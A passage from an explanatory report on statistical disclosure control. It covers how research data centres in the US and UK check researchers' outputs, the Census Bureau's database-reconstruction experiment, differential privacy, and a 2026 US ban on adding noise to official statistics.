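The same problem can arise in a study of workers. Suppose 950 of 1,000 people in a sample work for one firm and the other 50 each work somewhere else. Even with 1,000 people in the sample, their average pay largely reveals what that firm pays. FSRDC therefore requires a separate test of how many workers in the sample each firm employs.

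Ritchie doubts that dominance has much practical effect. To work out the largest firm's figure from a published total, the second-largest firm has to know that it is second, which it may not, and needs a fair idea of what the small firms sell. For example, he thinks BP and Shell, the two giants of British oil, already know more about each other than either could learn from a statistic. His argument is strongest for famous companies that already publish detailed accounts, since a private manufacturer with one serious competitor has more to lose from disclosure.

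### Medians, maximums and minimums

A median is often one real person's value, unlike an average, which combines everyone's. If 125 people are ranked by income, the median is the income of the 63rd. The same is true of a quartile or any other percentile that falls on a single record.

The American centres usually require a pseudo-percentile instead, which is the average of at least 11 records, with at least five on either side of the point of interest. Suppose the middle 11 incomes, in dollars, are 31,000, 31,400, 31,900, 32,300, 32,800, 33,500, 34,000, 34,100, 34,900, 35,600 and 36,900. The median is 33,500. The researcher publishes the average of all 11, rounded to 33,490, which is close to the median but is not any one person's income.

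A researcher who wants several percentiles has to use a non-overlapping group of 11 for each, which may be impossible in a small sample. But if 11 or more people share the same value, as might happen with a median age of 33, the researcher can usually publish it as it is.

Maximums and minimums are riskier because they belong to unusual people. FSRDC allows them only when at least 11 people or firms share the extreme value. A researcher can't release maximum earnings of $2.3 million if only one person earns that much, but can release a maximum of $150,000 if 20 people earn exactly that amount and the output passes the other tests.

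Ritchie would allow a true median if enough people are on each side of it, even if only one person has the median value. He reasons that an outsider rarely knows exactly where someone stands in the order. He is stricter about maximums, because they reveal something about everyone in the data, but would accept an extreme value that anyone could have expected, such as a lowest wage equal to the legal minimum. For medians, the American rule of averaging 11 neighbouring records seems a worthwhile precaution in a large sample, where it hardly changes the answer. In a small or very uneven sample, it could distort the result noticeably.

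### Regressions

A regression estimates how an outcome, such as pay, varies with several characteristics at once. Each coefficient is the estimated difference in pay associated with one characteristic, holding the others fixed. Most coefficients carry little risk because every record and every other variable in the model affects them. A reader can't recover a record by subtracting one coefficient from another, although this can work with averages.

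The exception is a regression that is really a table of averages. Suppose a researcher regresses the pay of a hospital's staff on one yes-or-no variable, whether the person is a surgeon. The intercept, $60,000, is the average pay of everyone who isn't a surgeon. The coefficient, $190,000, is the gap between that average and the average for surgeons. If the hospital has only one surgeon, adding the two numbers gives that surgeon's pay, $250,000.

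A model with more yes-or-no variables can have the same weakness if it includes every combination of them. Ritchie shows a wage regression with one variable for being male, one for being white and one for being both. Its coefficients reproduce the average hourly wages of four groups: 8.14, 11.13, 8.24 and 11.12. Statisticians call such a model saturated, and checkers have to judge it as they would a table, by looking at how many people are in each group. Ritchie put this regression in an exam for output checkers, and the vast majority failed to notice the problem.

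Once the regression includes another variable, such as age, its coefficients no longer correspond simply to group averages. The regression still fits a lone surgeon's pay exactly, but a reader would need to know the values of all the other variables to calculate it. Ritchie thinks this requires so much knowledge that checkers can ignore the risk, but FSRDC requires both the "yes" group and the "no" group to meet the minimum count whenever a researcher reports the coefficient on a yes-or-no variable. If the outcome is also yes or no, such as whether a person has a job, all four combinations must meet the minimum. A researcher who needs such a variable in the model but has no interest in its coefficient can leave the coefficient out of the table and avoid the test.

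A regression can also reveal a person's outcome if it uses too few records. When there are as many coefficients as records, the model fits every record perfectly, so anyone who knew the other characteristics of a person in the data could calculate that person's outcome. British checkers commonly want at least ten more records than coefficients. A competent researcher will have far more, because a model with so little data has no statistical value.

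Regressions on business data need one more check, because most of the records may come from one or two firms. FSRDC asks for a concentration test on the number of records per firm. This test is less demanding than testing every variable in the model, but researchers can use it only if they withhold at least one coefficient or include a continuous variable. British guidance also once recommended withholding a coefficient, but Ritchie no longer considers it necessary.

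### Graphs, programs and sentences

A scatter plot can disclose as much as a table of records, because each dot may be one person or firm. The American centres generally don't allow scatter plots of individual records. Ritchie is willing to judge them case by case, and discusses a plot of hourly wages against age in which a 19-year-old appears to earn about £70 an hour. The person might be an actor or a footballer, but the plot doesn't show a name, place or occupation, so Ritchie sees very little chance that anyone could identify them and concludes that it is safe to release. He would worry more if everyone in the data worked for one company, since the highest dot would probably be the chief executive.

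Researchers in the American centres can draw a kernel density plot instead of a scatter plot or a histogram. This is a smooth curve that shows where values are common and where they are rare. Even after smoothing, a firm far larger than the others may appear as a small separate bump at the end of the curve. FSRDC therefore requires at least three people or firms in each segment of the curve and normally has researchers cut 5% off each end.

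Researchers also have to remove the bandwidth, which measures how much the software smoothed the curve. Some programs print it in the legend and draw the curve one bandwidth beyond the largest value. If a curve of sales ends at $212 million and the legend gives a bandwidth of $12 million, the largest firm must have sales of about $200 million.

A graph's file format can also reveal data, because some image formats store the exact position of every point, so a reader can recover values that the eye couldn't distinguish. FSRDC accepts only formats that store a grid of pixels, and it also limits the resolution if the researcher hasn't rounded the data first.

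Programs can reveal confidential information even though they contain instructions rather than data, because researchers write them while looking at confidential records. This matters for publication because many journals now ask authors to publish their programs. A line that drops one firm in a named county because its sales exceed $900 million describes that firm. A list of counties in the code may reveal which counties a survey covered. FSRDC rules don't allow even a comment such as "Only a few observations were dropped here", because it describes the size of an implicit sample. As a rule of thumb, a program is ready for release if somebody could have written it without seeing the data.

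Sentences describing results need checking too. A statement that an effect is positive and statistically significant reveals little, and FSRDC has a quicker review for it. But if a researcher writes "the results are similar" and a similar result is already public, a reader can estimate the unpublished number. FSRDC therefore requires the same full set of tests for that statement as for the number itself.

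### Small areas and the 2026 ban on noise

Results for a small area are riskier because outsiders can match them with other information about the people who live there. The American centres set the minimum population for an area at that of the least populous state. Only about 4% of counties meet it on their own, so a national map of county estimates could show roughly 100 counties. The rule also covers implicit samples. For example, running the same analysis on Louisiana with and without New Orleans produces a result for New Orleans.

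To publish estimates for smaller areas, researchers usually have to add noise (small random changes to the figures). A true count of 104 might appear as 107. Noise helps against differencing because a reader who subtracts one altered figure from another no longer gets the true difference. But a change of three, which barely matters to a count of 10,000, can badly distort a count of eight.

In June 2026 the Department of Commerce's *Disclosure Avoidance for Statistical Products* (2026) banned adding noise to the statistics that the Census Bureau and the Bureau of Economic Analysis publish. The two agencies must now try coarsening first, by rounding, grouping or giving ranges, and may withhold figures only as a last resort. The ban also covers swapping records and creating synthetic ones, according to the Census Bureau's *Understanding the New Disclosure Avoidance Policy* (2026). The Census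 Bureau says noise had raised concerns about the accuracy and trustworthiness of its figures.

The order doesn't cover outside researchers who publish their own reports from a research data centre. They can still use noise if they state that the views are their own, so they may now be able to publish county estimates by a method that the Bureau itself can't use.

The change is considerable for official tables. According to PRB's online guide, *Disclosure Avoidance Explorer*, agencies have long used rounding and grouping, but generally alongside other methods rather than as the main defence. The Bureau of Economic Analysis was about to adopt noise when the order arrived, and has turned to grouping and rounding instead. The Census Bureau acknowledges that the permitted methods can reduce how much it publishes and in how much detail, especially about small places and groups, where the risk to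 confidentiality is highest.

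## Who decides what may leave, and by what rules?

In an American research data centre, the centre's administrator and a Disclosure Avoidance Officer at the Census Bureau usually both have to approve a result before it leaves. Hard cases go to the Bureau's Disclosure Review Board. In Britain, good practice is also to have two people check each output, but checkers there can usually depart from the numerical rules for a good reason. People who run these facilities disagree about whether checkers should have that freedom.

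### A request in an American centre

Suppose the economist who studies imports has finished a table of regression results for a paper. To request its release, the economist submits the results, a memo describing them, and supporting counts to show that the results are safe. The economist puts the results in one folder, which should contain only the files that the Bureau will email out. A second folder holds the memo, the counts, the programs and evidence that the results follow the rounding rules.

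The memo lists every sample behind the results, including the implicit ones, and the supporting figures show whether each passes the count and dominance tests, so reviewers can check the results without repeating the analysis. FSRDC requires this paperwork even when the actual risk is low.

The project's lead researcher has to agree to the request. The centre's administrator then checks that it is complete and looks for disclosure risks. The administrator can ask for changes but can't release the results alone. The economist has to stop editing the files at this point, because FSRDC treats a file edited during review as a new request.

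The Disclosure Avoidance Officer decides most requests. The officer has delegated authority to approve results under the Board's rules without consulting the Board. The officer can also ask for revisions, and rejects the request if the economist doesn't revise it enough. After approval, the Bureau emails the results with an approval number, which the economist must print in the paper. The format of the number shows whether an officer or the Board made the decision.

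An officer often has to refer small cells, small areas and unusual formats to the Board. The same goes for requests with too many numbers, since figures that are harmless alone can be revealing together. An officer may approve up to 5,000 estimates from the same or closely related samples, counting earlier releases. The number of people or firms in the main sample must also be at least 30 times the number of estimates, so with a sample of 12,000 firms, an officer may approve at most 400 estimates.

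The Board is an internal committee of 12 people that also clears the Bureau's official data releases, according to the North Carolina Office of State Budget and Management (2026). It meets on Mondays, and officers have to submit cases by noon on Wednesday. The economist and the administrator write a summary that describes the problem, how the economist will use the result, and why the Board should release it unchanged. They have to explain any specialist terms, because the members know statistics but come from different fields. The Board may suggest presenting the result in a way that makes the same point with less risk.

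Reviewers can refuse a result for reasons other than confidentiality. The Census Bureau doesn't release results outside the approved topic, or large tables that the proposal didn't describe. If a project uses another agency's data, that agency also reviews every request, even those that don't use its data.

The Board is also responsible for applying the June 2026 ban on adding noise to official statistics. Outside researchers' own papers are exempt, but in August the Bureau was still reviewing joint projects that directly involve its staff, as Hart (2026) reported in *Accuracy, Access, and Confidentiality*.

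### A request in Northern Ireland

The Honest Broker Service gives researchers access to health and social care records in Northern Ireland. Under its *Researcher Output Checking Procedures* (2026), researchers apply disclosure control themselves and then submit their results. Staff reject any output that breaks the rules or is hard to understand, and the researcher must correct and resubmit it. The procedures include no way to request an exception.

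Every cell in a table must contain at least ten people, unless it counts missing data. Zeros may appear only where no other number was possible, such as COVID-19 vaccinations in 2018. Researchers must submit graphs as flat images with no data attached, and must also provide the counts behind them. If staff find a hidden tab, or text in the same colour as the background, they investigate it as a possible breach. Researchers who deliberately hide data face sanctions, and their institutions may too.

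This strictness is unusual in Britain. *Quantitative Data*, a guide on a website for output checkers, says that all the major secure facilities for social science and public health, apart from those in Northern Ireland, let checkers make exceptions.

*Setting up output checking processes* (Green, Kendal and colleagues, 2024) describes good practice in British facilities. It recommends two checkers, with the second looking at an output only if the first has passed it. This saves time, but the second checker may trust the first too much.

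They also differ from the Census Bureau on whether checkers should make sure that results fall within a project's scope. They would ask researchers to confirm this, but wouldn't routinely check it. They had evidence of only two out-of-scope cases, and in both the subject was obviously different. In subtler cases a checker would struggle to prove that results were out of scope, since a study of low pay could reasonably include figures on housing, training or commuting.

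### Fixed rules or a checker's judgement

Under rules-based checking, an output can leave if it passes fixed yes-or-no tests. If no test covers the output, somebody has to write one. Under principles-based checking, a trained checker starts from rules of thumb and may depart from them for a stated reason.

*Understanding output checking* (Green, Ritchie and Smith, 2020), a report for the European Union's statistical office, sets out when a researcher can have an exception to the rules. The researcher must show that the output exposes nobody and is important to the research, and must not ask for exceptions often. A checker can therefore refuse a harmless table from someone who keeps asking, and can also refuse an output that passes every numerical test.

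A fixed threshold can block a result that reveals nothing new. Suppose a facility requires at least ten people in every cell, and a researcher submits a table of qualifications by age in which none of the 16- and 17-year-olds has a university degree. The zero falls below the threshold, although any reader would have expected it.

The same threshold can pass a result that exposes people. Suppose a survey finds that all 200 students who took part have tried cannabis. The cell contains 200 people, so it passes easily. But anyone who knows that a particular student took part now knows that this student has tried cannabis. Raising the threshold to 100 wouldn't help, because everybody gave the same answer.

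The facility could add a rule against publishing 0% or 100%. This would stop the cannabis figure, but it would also block the harmless zero, and researchers could get round it by accident. A checker would notice a statement that 0% of a group had a college education, but would be much less likely to notice that the same fact is revealed by reporting that 37% left school with no qualifications and 63% had school qualifications but nothing higher, which adds up to 100%. The Honest Broker Service exempts zeros that couldn't have been anything else, but somebody still has to judge which ones qualify.

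Fixed rules are more consistent than principles-based checking. Researchers know in advance what will pass, and official statisticians can treat the same table the same way every year. Two principles-based checkers may disagree about the same table. They may also become too cautious, because people will blame them for a leak but may never hear about a useful result they withheld.

Rules-based facilities are less consistent than they seem. According to the 2024 guide by Green and colleagues, all of them allow informal exceptions, and some ignore rules that don't suit research. Informal exceptions could be less fair than an open system of exceptions, since a researcher who doesn't know that exceptions exist won't ask for one.

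Fixed rules are also cheaper if staff actually apply them without exceptions, because a junior checker or a computer can compare a count with a threshold. Principles-based checking requires training for both researchers and checkers, and an experienced person must be available for unusual cases. Its supporters reply that informal exceptions to fixed rules need skilled staff anyway, and that trained researchers submit better requests. Yet the 2024 guide advises teams with only basic skills to follow rules as far as possible and keep exceptions to a minimum.

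Principles-based checking depends more on researchers' cooperation than rules-based checking does. The person asking for an exception usually knows the data better than the checker, and has to explain honestly why the output is safe. The 2024 guide says it is reasonable to assume that researchers tell the truth in these requests. That seems fair for academics who would lose their access if caught lying, but less so for someone who could profit from a leak. Rules-based checkers also rely on researchers to supply accurate counts, although a researcher has less chance of persuading them.

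By 2020 most European research centres described themselves as principles-based, with France an exception. A 2016 survey had found an even split. Some centres left the decision to researchers. The European Central Bank and the Belgian and Swedish centres checked no outputs, while Denmark checked all outputs from inexperienced researchers and a random selection from the rest.

The American centres combine the two approaches. Officers work from the Board's rules, and a researcher who wants an exception generally has to persuade the Board. But officers have some discretion. They can ask for more evidence than the rules require, and can let harmless details through when they review programs. For example, an officer would normally allow a line of code that selects women, even though it technically refers to the data.

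For research, the principles-based approach seems better where a facility has the staff for it, because researchers keep producing results that no existing rule covers. But the evidence for it comes largely from its supporters. Ritchie, who devised the original version of the Five Safes at ONS, co-wrote both the 2020 report and the 2024 guide.

### Judging the type before the numbers

Researchers use hundreds of different statistics, too many to have a separate rule for each. Instead, checkers can first identify the type of statistic and then look at the numbers.

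The simplest scheme sorts statistics into two types. A "safe" statistic, such as a regression coefficient, carries almost no risk because of its mathematical form, so the checker releases it if it meets a few simple conditions. An "unsafe" statistic, such as an average or a table of counts, stays in the research environment unless the researcher can show that the particular result is harmless.

The names "safe" and "unsafe" are misleading, since many "unsafe" statistics turn out to be harmless and "safe" ones can have exceptions, such as a regression that is really a table of averages. Some training courses now call safe statistics "low review" and unsafe ones "high review", which describes the checker's job better.

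In 2023 a British project called SACRO introduced narrower classes, known as "statbarns" (short for "statistical barns"). All the statistics in a class have a similar mathematical form, the same risks and the same remedies, so one set of rules covers them all. By July 2025 the project's classification had 14 classes, 12 of them fully described, according to *Quantitative Data*. Five of them cover much of what economists and health researchers produce:

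| What the researcher submits | Class | What the checker looks for |
|---|---|---|
| Table of counts or pie chart | Frequencies | Small cells, revealing zeros, differencing |
| Average or total | Linear aggregates | Small groups, one dominant firm, differencing |
| Median | Position | A value that belongs to one person |
| Highest or lowest value | Extreme values | A value that few people share |
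| Regression coefficient | Coefficients of association | Too few records, or a table of averages in disguise |

A pie chart shows the same counts as a table and can expose the same people. A checker who recognises this doesn't need a separate rule for pie charts.

Facilities can also sort requests by how much work they need. The 2020 report by Green and colleagues calls routine outputs "runners", such as a simple table that either meets the threshold or doesn't. "Repeaters" need some human judgement, "strangers" are rare cases that may call for new guidance, and "aliens" are requests outside the service, such as taking out the microdata. Junior staff could then clear the runners and leave the rest to experienced colleagues. The 2024 guide suggests researchers could sort their own requests this way, but reports no known case of a facility requiring it.

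### Releasing only the sign and significance

The American centres have a quicker review for output that omits the numerical estimates. This "sign and significance" output shows only whether an effect is positive or negative and whether it is statistically significant, meaning that chance alone would be unlikely to produce an estimate so far from zero.

Suppose a regression shows how a firm's sales vary with its size. A full table might give a coefficient of 2.34 and a standard error, which measures uncertainty, of 0.567. The reduced version gives only a plus sign and one or more asterisks for significance. A reader learns that larger firms sell more, but not how much more.

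When researchers want to release only the sign and significance of their results, FSRDC usually asks only for the number of people or firms in each sample, not the full set of supporting figures. These results generally don't count towards the limit on estimates, although an officer can send a very large batch to the Board. Researchers still have to do the usual population checks if the results could describe a small area.

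The lighter review is possible because signs are of little use for differencing. A reader who knows that an effect is positive in two overlapping samples can't use that to find out about the firms that are in only one of them. For the same reason, the researcher is free to change the sample later.

Researchers can release numbers for some results and only signs for others. In a paper about firm size, they might give the number for firm size and only the sign for firm age. They then have to provide the full set of supporting figures for that sample. If they release numbers for two samples and only signs for two others, they need the full figures for the first two samples and just the counts for the other two.

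A sentence can also qualify, such as "The effect of firm age is positive and statistically significant." So can a statement that two groups' average earnings differ significantly, as long as the researcher releases neither average. If the researcher releases one, readers can infer something about the size of the other from the comparison, so FSRDC counts the unreleased average towards the limit on estimates.

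"The results are similar" and "the effect is large" don't qualify, because both describe the size of an effect. Economists can get this wrong without realizing, since they often write that their results were similar when they tried another method. They could write instead that the effect remained positive and significant.

Output that shows only the sign and significance of an estimate is useful for conference talks and for showing journal referees that a finding holds under a different method. It is a poor basis for policy because it omits the size of the effect. A training scheme that raises pay by 0.1% and one that raises it by 20% could both appear as a plus sign with asterisks.

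### Delays, refusals and mistakes

In February 2026 the Census Bureau told researchers to allow at least six weeks for an ordinary release. In 2024 FSRDC had advised at least eight, counting from when the officer received the request. Sign and significance results take about one week. These are planning estimates, not measured times, so they don't prove that the process has become faster. Requests that go to the Board can take longer, and officials won't hurry for a conference deadline.

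The Census Bureau lost at least 15% of its staff in 2025, according to a report covered by Newsday. That figure is for the whole agency and doesn't show how many output reviewers left or whether reviews slowed as a result.

The Honest Broker Service allows up to 20 working days for final results and up to five for a conference or journal abstract. Its maximum for an ordinary request is about two weeks shorter than the minimum American researchers have to plan for. The American paperwork on implicit samples and the extra layer of review may explain part of the difference.

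The 2024 guide by Green and colleagues advises facilities not to promise a long turnaround just to be safe, because checking tends to expand to fill the time available. For example, it says a facility that clears 85% of requests in one day and another 10% in three should promise a response within three days and tell researchers when an unusual case will take longer. These percentages are invented, so they aren't evidence that British facilities work this quickly. The guide also recommends separately recording time spent waiting for researchers or data owners, since checkers can't control it.

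Figures on workload are scarce. At its busiest, the ONS's Virtual Microdata Laboratory received about 2,500 requests a year, or roughly ten each working day. One person handled the day's requests, usually within half an hour. A typical request contained several regressions and a couple of tables, and handling it in about three minutes was feasible only because most of the output was low-risk.

Rejection rates are harder to find. Staff at the laboratory believed they refused around 5% of requests, but they kept no figures. The American handbooks don't give a rate, and the 2024 guide says there is little agreement on what facilities should measure. A low rate would be hard to interpret, because it could mean that researchers were careful or that checkers were lenient.

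None of these sources gives an error rate for checkers. Wrongly blocked results leave no trace outside the facility, and a facility may never learn that it released something revealing unless somebody uses it. The exam question that most output checkers got wrong, on a regression that was really a table of averages, suggests that they can miss unusual problems, but it is little evidence of how often they make mistakes with ordinary tables. Facilities could estimate the error rate better by counting how often the second checker finds a problem that the first one missed, which the 2024 guide lists as a possible measure, although this would leave out mistakes that both checkers miss.

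## Can many safe releases add up to an unsafe one?

Suppose a report on three people gives their mean age as 40, their median age as 35, and the gap between the youngest and the oldest as 25 years. The ages must add up to 120. The middle person is 35, so the other two ages add up to 85, and because they are 25 years apart, they must be 30 and 55. Any one of these figures alone would leave many possible sets of ages, but together they leave only one.

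Statisticians call this database reconstruction, working backwards from published statistics to the records behind them. Differencing exposes only the few records by which two samples differ, whereas reconstruction solves for all the records at once. Reconstructing a larger group's records requires a computer but works the same way. Every accurate statistic rules out some possible sets of records, and enough statistics can rule out all but one.

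### Why small changes to the figures may not help

An obvious defence is to alter each figure slightly. Dinur and Nissim (2003), in *Revealing Information While Preserving Privacy*, studied this defence for a database with one yes-or-no fact about each of n people. The attacker can ask how many people in any chosen group have a "yes". Dinur and Nissim proved that unless the alterations to the answers are at least on the order of √n, an attacker who asks enough questions can reconstruct most of the database in a practical amount of computing time.

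For a hospital with 10,000 patients, √n is 100. If the hospital changed each answer by only two or three, an attacker could still find out who has a particular disease. The theorem gives only the order of magnitude, so 100 is not an exact threshold.

The attacker in the theorem can choose the groups and ask thousands of questions, but readers of research papers have only what the researchers published. A census comes closer to the attacker's situation in the theorem because it produces an enormous number of counts about the same people.

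### The Census Bureau attacks its own tables

The Census Bureau published more than 150 billion statistics from the 2010 census. Many describe a single census block, the smallest area the Bureau uses, which may have only one resident. The Bureau was much more careful with individual records, releasing only a 10% sample and identifying no area with fewer than 100,000 people. It assumed that combining people's records into tables already protected them.

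Abowd, Adams and colleagues tested that assumption for the Bureau in *A Simulated Reconstruction and Reidentification Attack on the 2010 U.S. Census* (2023). They used 34 of the 180 published sets of tables to reconstruct every person's block, sex, age, race and ethnicity (Hispanic or not).

In a very small block, anyone can combine tables by hand to get a description of a resident that no single table contains. One table shows that a block in Yankton, South Dakota, has a single resident, who is white. A second shows that this resident is a man aged 25 to 29, and a third shows that he isn't Hispanic.

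For larger blocks, the researchers treated each published count as an equation. The unknowns were the numbers of people of each possible kind, which had to be whole numbers. The researchers used commercial software to search for a set of records that reproduced every table, then ran a second calculation to find how far any other solution could differ from the first.

In 70% of inhabited blocks, home to 97 million people, only one solution was possible when ages were put into 38 groups. An attacker could establish this from the public tables alone. When the researchers left out two of the 34 tables, they could be certain about only 83 million people, so the extra tables made a large difference.

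The 97 million records exactly match the file the Bureau used to make the tables. They don't always match what people wrote on their forms, because the Bureau had first swapped some households between areas. Nationally, 91.9% of the reconstructed records agreed with the original responses when ages were compared by group, and 46.6% agreed when exact ages were compared.

Reconstructed records have no names. Abowd and Hawes (2022) acknowledge in *Confidentiality Protection in the 2020 US Census of Population and Housing* that reconstruction isn't a disclosure by itself. To attach names, Abowd and colleagues matched the records to two lists by block, sex and age. The first combined commercial data that anyone could have bought around 2010. The second came from the census itself, with race and ethnicity removed, to imitate an attacker with excellent information. They then checked how often the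 match gave a named person the correct race and ethnicity.

| People and outside list | Matched | Correct | Share correct | Share correct by guessing the block's most common group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone, commercial list | 166.1 million | 68.5 million | 41.2% | 45.9% |
| Everyone, census-quality list | 267.8 million | 208.5 million | 77.9% | 76.6% |
| Most exposed people, commercial list | 587,000 | 560,000 | 95.4% | 3.3% |
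| Most exposed people, census-quality list | 2.4 million | 2.3 million | 95.2% | 2.5% |

The "most exposed people" live in blocks with only one possible solution. Nobody else in their block shares their sex and age group, and their race or ethnicity differs from the most common one there. The census-quality list includes about 3.4 million such people, and the attack matched 2.4 million of them.

### How much of it was chance?

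The results for everyone look weak compared with simple guessing. In *The Role of Chance in the Census Bureau Database Reconstruction Experiment*, Ruggles and Van Riper (2021) made this objection to an earlier version of the experiment. In that version, 46.48% of reconstructed records matched a real person on block, exact age, sex, race and ethnicity, but the Bureau hadn't calculated how many would match by chance.

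They did so by simulating 10,000 blocks, filling each with people whose ages and sexes they drew at random from the national population. They then drew new combinations of age and sex, looked for them in each block, and found a match 52.6% of the time. Assigning everyone in a block the block's most common race and ethnicity would be right 77.8% of the time. Multiplying the two rates gives 40.9%, not far below the Bureau's 46.48%.

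Their explanation also fits a pattern in the Bureau's results. The match rate was higher in large blocks, although small blocks should be easier to reconstruct. A large block is more likely to contain, for example, a 43-year-old woman, so a record describing one is more likely to find a match there even without any reconstruction.

Abowd and colleagues reply that the simulation overstated how often random guesses would be right, because it let several guesses match the same resident. Their own method pairs each resident with at most one record. They also argue that the overall match rate is the wrong measure. In Lincoln County, West Virginia, 96.7% of people identified as white alone in 2020, so anyone could guess a resident's race with confidence, even if that resident had never filled in a form. The census is meant to provide this kind of knowledge about places.

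Some critics agree on that principle. Francis (2022), in *A Note on the Misinterpretation of the US Census Re-identification Attack*, also predicted race from the majority in each block and called the exercise a "non-attack". The disagreement is about people for whom that guess is wrong. Jarmin, Abowd and colleagues (2023), in *An In-Depth Examination of Requirements for Disclosure Risk Assessment*, argue that confidentiality must protect the ways a person differs from a statistical prediction. For the most exposed group, guessing the majority was right about 3% of the time and the attack about 95%, a gap too large to be explained by luck.

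Ruggles and Van Riper were therefore right that the headline match rate proved little, and the Bureau's newer figures support this. But those figures also show that the tables exposed a minority of people. The two sides agree more than the argument suggests about how tables can be turned into individual records. Ruggles and Van Riper note that anyone can rearrange one set of block tables into nearly perfect individual records, with ages in five-year groups.

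How much harm this could do is less clear. The 95.4% for the commercial list covers only people whom the list placed in the correct block, and a real attacker wouldn't know which people those were. Only 37% of the commercial records agreed with the census on person, block, sex and age group. Ruggles and Van Riper add that race, age and sex are often available from voter registers and other public sources, so few attackers would bother to reconstruct them. Abowd and colleagues answer that they used race as an illustration, and that a similar attack might reveal an adopted child or a same-sex marriage, though they didn't attempt those reconstructions.

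### How research centres limit the number of estimates

The American research data centres respond to this risk by counting the estimates that researchers take out. An officer can approve up to 5,000 estimates without the Disclosure Review Board, provided the sample has at least 30 people or firms for each estimate. For samples smaller than 150,000, this minimum limits researchers to fewer than 5,000 estimates.

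FSRDC defines an estimate more broadly than a researcher might expect:

| What the researcher releases | Estimates |
|---|---|
| A coefficient with its standard error | 1 |
| A separate test statistic, such as a p-value | 1 |
| The size of a sample, however many tables repeat it | 1 |
| A second standard error for the same coefficient | ½ |
| A density curve drawn from 40 points | 40 |
| A confidence interval that readers could calculate from other released figures | 0 |
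| A corrected version of an earlier estimate | 1 more |

Suppose a paper has five regressions on one sample of firms, each with eight coefficients, which makes 40 estimates. Recalculating all the standard errors by another method adds 20, the sample size adds 1, and a density curve with 40 points brings the total to 101. An officer can approve the paper only if the sample has at least 3,030 firms.

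Asking the same people again usually doesn't enlarge the sample. If 1,000 people answer a survey every year for five years, they still count as 1,000 people, unless the researcher reports the results separately by year. Researchers also can't avoid the limits by splitting a request or slightly altering a sample. Reviewers who notice will treat the pieces as one request and may reject it.

These limits allow far fewer statistics than the Bureau published in 2010. The tables that Abowd and colleagues used contain about 5 billion independent statistics for inhabited areas, or 16 for every person in the country. Under the research centres' rule, a project goes to the Board once it passes one estimate for every 30 people.

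But a limit on volume doesn't measure what an attacker could learn. A coefficient that reveals almost nothing counts the same as an average for a small group. The count also depends on researchers tracking their own releases, and FSRDC accepts that they may not be able to know everything others have published from the same data. Two unrelated projects could each stay within 5,000 estimates and together release nearly 10,000.

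### What differential privacy guarantees

Differential privacy is a mathematical limit on how much any one person's record can change the probability of a published result. Microsoft's *Database Privacy* describes the aim as a system that behaves in essentially the same way whether or not any individual's data are in it. A method M, which includes some randomness, satisfies the definition if

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S]

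Here D and D′ are any two datasets that differ by one person's record, and S is any set of possible results. The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the protection. If ε is 0, the results can't depend on the data at all. If ε is 0.1, e^ε is about 1.105, so adding or removing one person can make any result at most 10.5% more likely.

A statistician can publish a count with this guarantee by adding noise from the Laplace distribution, in which small changes are common and large ones increasingly rare. One person can change a count by at most 1, so the average size of the noise has to be 1/ε, which is 10 when ε is 0.1. The standard deviation is then about 14, and 95% of published counts fall within 30 of the true count. A true count of 8 could easily be published as 20 or −4.

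Each further release weakens the protection. If a researcher publishes the same count 20 times with fresh noise, a reader can average the 20 figures and remove much of the noise. Under the definition, the values of ε add up across releases, whether they repeat one statistic or cover different ones. Twenty releases at 0.1 have a total ε of 2, and e² is about 7.4, so one person's presence in the data can make a given set of results up to about 7.4 times more likely.

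Suppose an intruder thinks there is a 50% chance that a particular person is in the data and knows every other record. After one release, the intruder can be at most 52.5% sure that the person is there, and after 20 releases at most 88% sure. The intruder may learn much less. To keep the total ε at 0.1 over 20 releases, the researcher would have to use an ε of 0.005 for each, which would raise the average noise in every count from 10 to 200.

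### What happened when the census used it

The Bureau adopted differential privacy for the 2020 census. Abowd and colleagues applied the 2020 system to the 2010 responses and repeated their attack with the census-quality list. For the most exposed people, the share of correct matches fell from 95.2% to 21.8%. That was only slightly better than guessing at random in proportion to the make-up of each block, which was right 20.2% of the time.

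They also tried swapping half of all homes with homes elsewhere. The attack was still right 77.9% of the time, and most of the statistics were far less accurate than under the 2020 system. Withholding small counts, as the Bureau did in 1980, would have removed up to 87.7% of the block tables that states use to draw voting districts. Bureau staff and contractors made these comparisons, and they were defending a decision the Bureau had already made.

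The Commerce Department's June 2026 ban on adding noise rules out this method for official statistics. Jarosz, Lee and Dick (2026) report in *How Will Methodology Restrictions Affect Demographic and Economic Data?* that Census Bureau leaders confirmed in August that the ban covers methods with a formal privacy guarantee. Before the ban, the Bureau had chosen such methods for every block's population count in the 2030 census, according to its *Announcing the 2030 Census Disclosure Avoidance Research Program*.

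The risk of reconstruction remains, and the Bureau's acting director, George Cook, said the law still prohibits publishing information that would let someone re-identify people this way. Bureau leaders also cautioned that the last noise-free file for drawing voting districts dates from 1980, when the Bureau published less information about race and gave block figures only for some areas. In *Commerce's Data Privacy Directive Could Weaken Tax Policy Analysis*, Johnson and Bowen object that the order moves the Bureau back towards standards that its own experiments had shown to be insufficient.

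### Should research results carry this kind of noise?

Outside researchers can still use differential privacy in their own papers, and FSRDC doesn't require them to round results they protect with noise. The great advantage of differential privacy is that its guarantee still holds as releases accumulate. A centre could add up ε across releases without searching for every implicit sample or guessing what readers already know. It could also publish the amount of noise it uses, whereas the Bureau has to keep the p in its dominance test secret.

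The main drawback is a loss of accuracy, which is worse for amounts of money than for counts. Suppose a researcher wants the average pay of 1,000 people and caps individual pay at $500,000. One person can change the total by up to $500,000, so with an ε of 0.1 the average noise is $5 million in the total, or $5,000 in the average pay. With 100,000 people, the noise in the average pay would be only $50. Business data are harder still, because one firm's sales may be thousands of times larger than another's.

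Somebody would also have to divide the privacy budget, the total ε that a centre allows for a dataset. If the 70 or so projects using the ONS's dataset on schooling and earnings shared a total ε of 2 and each released 100 counts, every count would have an ε of about 0.0003 and an average error of 3,500. More refined accounting that allows a tiny chance of the guarantee failing could reduce the error to a few hundred, but that would still ruin many studies of small groups. The centre would also have to decide how much of the budget to reserve for researchers who apply later. It could instead give each project its own budget, but the guarantee would weaken with every new project.

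Opponents can also argue that research results are too varied to be combined as the census tables were. All the 2010 tables described the same people in consistent categories, so every new table added equations about the same unknowns. Research papers use different samples, definitions and models. If one economist drops part-time workers and another adjusts pay for inflation, an attacker has to reproduce both sets of choices before combining their results. Ritchie has doubts about differencing between projects for the same reason.

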